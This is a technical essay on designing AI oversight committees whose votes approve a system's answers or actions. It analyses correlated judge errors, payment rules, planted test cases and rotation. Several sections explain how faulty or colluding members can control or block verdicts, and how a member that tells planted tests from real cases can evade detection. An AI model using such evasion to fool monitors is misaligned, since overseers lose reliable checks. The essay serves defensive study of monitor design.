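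Suppose five agents vote on yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time. If instead all five fail together on 10% of questions and err independently on the rest, each is still wrong 20% of the time, but the majority is wrong 11% of the time. Adding more copies cannot bring this below 10%.

Running many copies of one model weakens fault limits more, because these limits count faulty members and one cause can produce many of them. If three members of a pool of nine run on one model, a single text that corrupts that model makes all three faulty, and a pool of nine can tolerate only two faulty members when reaching agreement by unsigned messages. To survive the failure of any one model, the pool can run at most two agents on each, so it needs at least five models.

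MiniRep handles copies by capping clone groups, but this requires identifying which agents are copies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a registry such as ERC-8004 could provide that information. However, the standard's registration file does not require a field for the model, and an owner can change the model behind an agent while the agent keeps its name and ratings.

A master that audits can get some of this information without a registry by recording which agents fail on the same tasks. In the voting example, two agents with independent errors would both be wrong on about 4 of 100 audited tasks, and two with the shared weakness on about 11. The master could then give less combined weight to a pair that often fails together, whether they are copies, different models with the same blind spot, or two names with one owner. This catches only weaknesses that have already shown up in an audit,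 so copies will look independent until the master has seen them fail together.

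## Oversight committees with unpredictable members

An oversight committee votes on whether to accept an AI system's answer or allow an action the system has proposed. Its members can be language models, people or programs. Some members will be wrong by accident, and others may be wrong on purpose or for no reason anyone can find.

### A committee of nine

Suppose nine members vote yes or no, the majority decides, and each honest member is right 80% of the time. The table shows how often the committee is right.

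| Faulty members | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 85.3% |
| Two vote at random | 94.5% | 84.4% |
| Two are always wrong | 85.2% | 76.9% |
| Three are always wrong | 65.5% | 68.9% |
| Four are always wrong | 32.8% | 53.6% |

Always-wrong members do much more damage than random ones. When errors are independent, two random voters lower the committee's accuracy by 3.5 points, while two always-wrong members lower it by 12.8. With three always-wrong members, the committee does worse than a single honest member would. With four, still a minority, the committee is right only if all five honest members are right.

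The worst an arbitrarily faulty member can do on any one yes-or-no case is vote wrongly, so the last three rows also show the most harm such members can do.

The last column uses a formula that *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) applies to juries of language models. The chance q that an honest member gets a case right varies with the case's difficulty. This chance follows a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where p is the average accuracy, s is 1/ρ − 1, and ρ is the correlation between two members' errors. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 1/3, the parameters are 1.6 and 0.4.

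Correlation between members lowers the committee's accuracy by almost 13 points when no member is faulty. When three members are always wrong, correlation helps, because the honest members must be nearly unanimous to win the vote, and correlated members are more often all correct at the same time.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

A model that gives a wrong answer may give a different one when asked again, or it may repeat the mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how much of models' error is of each kind. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

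error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its individual answers around that average.

Two members can have the same accuracy and need opposite treatment. Suppose one has a 20% chance of error on every case. A majority of nine independent votes from copies of it is right 98% of the time. Another always gets the same fifth of cases wrong, so a majority of nine votes from its copies is right 80% of the time, the same as a single vote. Extra votes can even lower accuracy. If a model gets a particular case right 40% of the time, a majority of nine independent votes from it is right only 27% of the time.

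Hägele and colleagues tested the effect of averaging answers from OpenAI's o4-mini on difficult science questions. They collected 320 answers to each question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change.

They also found that the share of error due to variance rises as models reason for longer or take more actions. They saw this in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. This is partly because reasoning tends to be longer on hard questions. But among answers to the same question, the longer ones were also much less consistent, with about the same accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

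On this evidence, a capable agent that fails at a long task is more likely to fail erratically than to pursue a wrong goal steadily. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging over attempts rarely helps the agent itself, because it usually cannot undo an action and try again. A committee that votes before the action can use averaging, because its members can judge the same proposal repeatedly.

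The committee's own errors may instead come from bias, which more votes cannot remove. Yang and colleagues had each model judge the same pair of answers several times and measured the correlation between its errors. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. When votes are simply right or wrong, variance makes up a share p(1 − ρ) of the error, where p is the probability that a vote is right and ρ is the correlation between errors. Variance therefore accounts for at most 6% of these Qwen3 judges' error and at most 34% of the MiniMax judges', and the rest is bias. With the smallest Qwen3 model, one vote was right 46.3% of the time, three votes 47.5% and five votes 48.2%.

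The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Choosing the better of two answers is a short task, while Hägele and colleagues found the largest share of variance in long tasks. A committee whose members each carry out a long investigation might gain more from extra votes than one whose members give quick verdicts.

Neither study covers members that are faulty in the stronger sense. Hägele and colleagues used tasks with known answers and believe that the models' training objectives suited those tasks. They expect bias to dominate where the objective is badly specified. Their figures are also averages over ordinary questions, so a member that behaves perfectly until one chosen case would hardly change the results.

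### Panels against single judges

Different models often make the same mistakes, as the previous section showed. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how much this weakens a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The panel took four tests of 1,000 items each. In three of them, the models judged how two sentences relate or which explanation fits a story, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. In the fourth, RewardBench, they judged which of two responses was better.

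| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Equivalent number of independent votes | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The panel never clearly beat its best member, and on three tests it did worse. The last row comes from the formula for correlated forecasters in the previous section. The average correlation between two judges' errors ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, so the correlation of one-third for the committee of nine in the first table is at the favourable end of that range.

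Comparing a panel with its best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because nobody can pick that judge without knowing the answers. On MNLI the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel beat a judge picked at random by 4.5 points. Kohli notes that earlier work favouring panels, by Verga and colleagues in 2024, compared them with the average judge. A panel therefore protects against choosing a bad judge, but a designer who can test the candidates may do better with the best one alone. Some of the errors are also debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

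Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI to 69.2%. Using judges from different developers did not guarantee different errors, since each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies.

Newer models also share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return only a probability for each permitted verdict. Every judge received the same 5,003 pairs, each with one criterion and a text that people had already judged, such as an essay, a chat reply or a chemistry answer. When Jev was most confident but wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected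 if errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. One developer's habits cannot fully explain these shared errors, because the decision models write no reasoning.

A committee's verdict can still be biased by which developers' models serve on it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) had judges compare pairs of responses and found, after correcting for measurement error, that all four model families it tested favoured responses from their own family. A committee that reviews a system should therefore not consist mostly of models from that system's family.

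### Paying members to agree with the verdict

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, propose a network in which programs, language models and people audit the reasoning of AI systems for pay. The scoring and payment rules are the same as in an earlier paper of the same name by Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025). An audit has five steps:

1. The network cuts the system's reasoning into segments and sends each one to seats of a single kind. Programs check calculations and code, language models check ordinary steps, and people judge strategy, safety and appeals.
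2. It draws members at random, with chances proportional to their stakes.
3. Each member submits a scrambled vote and unscrambles it only after voting has closed, so that nobody can copy. A member that fails to do so loses its stake for that round.
4. The segment passes if members with at least 66% of the committee's stake approve it.
5. A human member earns 6 if its vote matches the verdict. Otherwise it either gets nothing or loses 8.

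The chance of losing 8 depends on the member's reputation score, a moving average. After each vote, the network multiplies the old score by 0.9 and adds 0.1 if the vote matched the verdict. If the vote didn't match, the member then loses 8 with probability 0.2 + 0.3 × (1 − score).

Older votes quickly lose weight in the score. A member at zero climbs to 0.65 after ten matching votes. A member with a perfect score that casts one wrong vote falls to 0.9 and returns to 0.99 after 22 more matching votes. The score affects only the risk of slashing. Stake determines who gets a seat and how much a vote counts.

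Huang and colleagues assume that people are wrong 30% of the time. At the highest slashing rate, an honest person then expects

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 8 × 0.5 = 3.0

per segment, and a member that is always wrong expects −0.5 × 8 = −4.0. Over a day of 1,440 segments, they put the chance that an honest member fails to make a profit below 10⁻⁸⁰. But these figures assume that the verdict is always right.

A committee with five human seats is often wrong. It passes a segment when at least four of the five members approve. If 10% of people are malicious and the rest vote correctly 70% of the time, a random seat votes correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Huang and colleagues report that 84.7% of valid segments then pass, but their formula gives 39%. The same committee passes about 7% of invalid segments. Both papers claim correct results with up to 30% malicious participants. At 30%, this committee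 would pass 18% of valid segments and 20% of invalid ones, so a user could not treat a pass as evidence that a segment is valid.

Now suppose that always-wrong members control the verdict. An honest person is right 70% of the time and therefore disagrees with the verdict 70% of the time. The expected payment becomes

0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 8 × 0.5 = −1.0,

while each always-wrong member earns 6. The honest members' scores drift down towards 0.3 and the faulty members' scores climb towards 1. A strategic member does best by voting with the faulty ones, which makes their majority larger.

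Faulty members can make a valid segment fail without holding a majority. In a committee of nine with equal stakes, a segment needs six approvals, so four members who always vote wrongly can block a valid segment that the other five approve. The rule then treats those five as mistaken.

Strategic members can also get this result by colluding. In *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, Han, Tao and colleagues (2025) calculate how large a colluding group must be to profit from payments for agreement. With the beliefs and payments in one of their examples, 28 members out of 100 each earn more by always giving the more common report than by reporting honestly. In a committee of nine, a group of four would profit from the same payments.

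### Test cases with known answers

A designer can reduce this dependence on the majority by planting cases with known answers. Suppose a share h of cases are planted, members cannot recognize them, and the network pays for them according to the known answers. If always-wrong members control the verdict on every unplanted case, an honest member's expected payment per case is 3h − (1 − h), and an always-wrong member's is −4h + 6(1 − h).

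| Share of planted cases | Honest member | Always-wrong member |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 6.0 |
| 25% | 0 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0 |

Honest voting pays better than wrong voting only when more than half the cases are planted, and planting that many would waste most of the committee's work. Paying only for planted cases, and nothing for agreement, wastes much less. If 5% of cases are planted and the payments for them are 20 times as large, honest members earn 3.0 per case on average and always-wrong members lose 4.0, whoever holds the majority. Individual payments then vary widely, as with the enlarged payments for rare audits described earlier, because a single slash takes 160 and honest members are wrong on 30% of cases.

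The designer can also use planted cases to decide which members to remove. If the designer removes any member that fails at least six of ten planted cases, this excludes every member that is always wrong, 38% of random voters and 0.6% of honest members that are right 80% of the time. Removing members that fail at least nine of 20 excludes 75% of random voters and 1% of those honest members. If 5% of cases are planted, it takes 200 cases to test a member on ten planted ones.

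Huang and colleagues use planted cases only in the part of their design where people label training data. The quality score there has four parts, including performance on planted items and agreement with other labellers. Using planted cases in audits of reasoning as well would fix much of what is wrong with the payment rule.

Giving every member the same test cases can reveal shared blind spots. *JuryProbe* (2026) does this for panels that check facts without access to sources, deliberately corrupting factual claims and measuring how often the judges miss the same corruption. In Kohli's data, the estimate of how many independent votes a panel contains stabilized after about 200 items, so measuring correlation takes far more test cases than catching a member that is always wrong.

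Planted test cases will not reveal a weakness that the designer shares with the committee, because the designer has to think of a failure before planting it. Like audits, they also miss an arbitrarily faulty member that behaves correctly until one important case. If the member can tell planted cases from real ones, it can fail on any real case without the tests catching it.

### Seats, rotation and weight

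Extra seats help more when some members are faulty than when none are. With a correlation of one-third and no faulty members, a committee of three is right 83.2% of the time, a committee of five 84.4% and a committee of nine 85.3%, and no committee of any size can exceed 86.8%. Kohli also finds that five judges provide 90% of the independence that nine do. But if two members are always wrong, a committee of five is right only 62% of the time, compared with 77% for a committee of nine. Five or fewer seats are therefore enough if the designer is confident that no member is faulty. Otherwise, the committee should have more.

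Members can also see the two answers in different orders. MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when Yang and colleagues swapped the order, and all nine of Kohli's judges favoured the first answer. If half the members see the answers in reverse order, votes that depend on position tend to cancel out. This requires no extra resources, but it removes only one source of shared error.

Rotation spreads the risk of a bad committee without reducing it. Suppose a designer draws nine members from a large pool in which two-ninths are always wrong and the rest make independent errors. The average committee is right 78% of the time, compared with 85% for a committee with exactly two always-wrong members, because drawing extra always-wrong members lowers accuracy more than drawing fewer raises it. About 3% of draws have an always-wrong majority. A permanent committee with such a majority gets every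 case wrong, while drawing a new committee for each case sends only 3% of cases to one. Huang and colleagues add that a random draw makes it harder for an attacker to target a particular case. That is the better argument for rotation, since an attacker who knows the members in advance can bribe them or study their weaknesses.

For serious actions, the designer can draw a fixed number of committee members from each of several groups, such as people and different model families. This prevents one group from filling the committee by chance, but it helps only if the faulty members are concentrated in particular groups.

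There is little evidence that unequal weights improve verdicts. Kohli weighted each judge by its accuracy on items with known answers, and gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other three tests. Steeper weights, such as the log-odds weights discussed earlier, let three trusted members overrule seven others. Capping each member's weight therefore sacrifices little accuracy and limits what a trusted member can do if it starts acting against the committee.

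TRUST has no such cap in its voting rule and counts stake twice. A member with four times the usual stake is roughly four times as likely to get a seat, and its vote weighs four times as much. In a committee of nine where the other eight have equal stakes, a member with slightly more than four times their stake can block any segment alone. Drawing members by stake but giving each member one vote would remove this veto and still make false names expensive.

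### Removal or a smaller vote

When a member looks unreliable, the designer can remove it or give its vote less weight. The table shows the effect of doing either to two members of the committee of nine, assuming that errors are independent and ties are broken at random.

| Treatment of the two members | They are always wrong | They are honest, and so is everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Full votes | 85.2% | 98.0% |
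| Half votes | 90.9% | 97.4% |
| Removed | 96.7% | 96.7% |

Removing the two suspected members gains 11.5 points if they are always wrong and loses 1.4 points if they are not, so it improves the average verdict if there is more than an 11% chance that the suspicion is right. With correlated errors, a mistaken removal loses only about 0.4 points, because an honest member mostly repeats what the others know. Removal also helped Kohli's panel of nine judges, whose accuracy on MNLI rose when any one of six judges was left out. Leaving out Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points.

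Removal does better than half-measures in these figures, which were calculated with the other seven members honest. If the designer removes two honest members and leaves two always-wrong ones in place, accuracy falls from 85% to 74%. This is likely to happen when the committee removes members for disagreeing with a verdict that faulty members control, so removal should depend on test cases instead. A removed member need not lose its deposit. The committee can therefore remove an honest member after a run of bad luck without the wrongful slashing described earlier, and readmit it after further tests.

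### Abstention and appeal

A committee can also refer a case to a person when too few members agree, but disagreement is a good sign of error only when members err independently. Suppose a committee of nine decides a case only if at least seven members agree. If their errors are independent, it decides 74% of cases and gets about 1 in 2,400 of those wrong. If their errors have a correlation of one-third, it decides 77% and gets 8% of those wrong.

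In Kohli's results on MNLI, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1%. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. They disagreed on the other 681 items, and the majority was wrong on about 251. Appealing every disputed item to a person who always gave the right answer would therefore correct 90% of the panel's errors, but that person would have to read more than two-thirds of all items.

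Appealing to another model is cheaper but less effective. Rao and Callison-Burch passed a decision model's least confident verdicts to a language model. The decision models' confidence helped identify their errors on six of the seven tests that used graded ratings. But even with thresholds chosen after seeing the answers, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. Using more expensive language models as the second stage gained at most 1.7 points. Letting individual members abstain when unsure has the same limit, because the errors that models share include their most confident ones.

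Raising the threshold for approval is another way to be careful, but it also leads the committee to reject more good actions. In the committee of nine with two always-wrong members and independent errors, a simple majority approves 15% of bad actions and rejects 15% of good ones. If approval takes six votes, as under TRUST's two-thirds rule, the committee approves only 3% of bad actions but rejects 42% of good ones. The stricter rule may make sense for deleting a database but not for correcting a spelling mistake. Wrongly rejecting an action does less harm if the action then goes to a person instead of being cancelled.

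The quality of an appeal depends on who hears it. Huang and colleagues send appeals to people, but assume that people are wrong 30% of the time and language models 5%. The two rates are not directly comparable, because people get the harder cases in their design. People can still be useful because they make different errors. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models provide. However, Kohli treats the people as interchangeable and bases the estimate on short questions about language, not reviews of an AI system's actions.

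Unanimous approvals also need some checking, because an appeal triggered by disagreement never covers them. *JuryProbe* checks the approvals it classes as high-risk against sources. A designer without such a classifier can send a random sample to a person. In Kohli's data, sampling a tenth of the unanimous items would give that person 32 more items to read, including about three of the 29 shared errors. A sample of that size gives a rough estimate of how often the panel members are wrong together, but it leaves most of those errors uncorrected.
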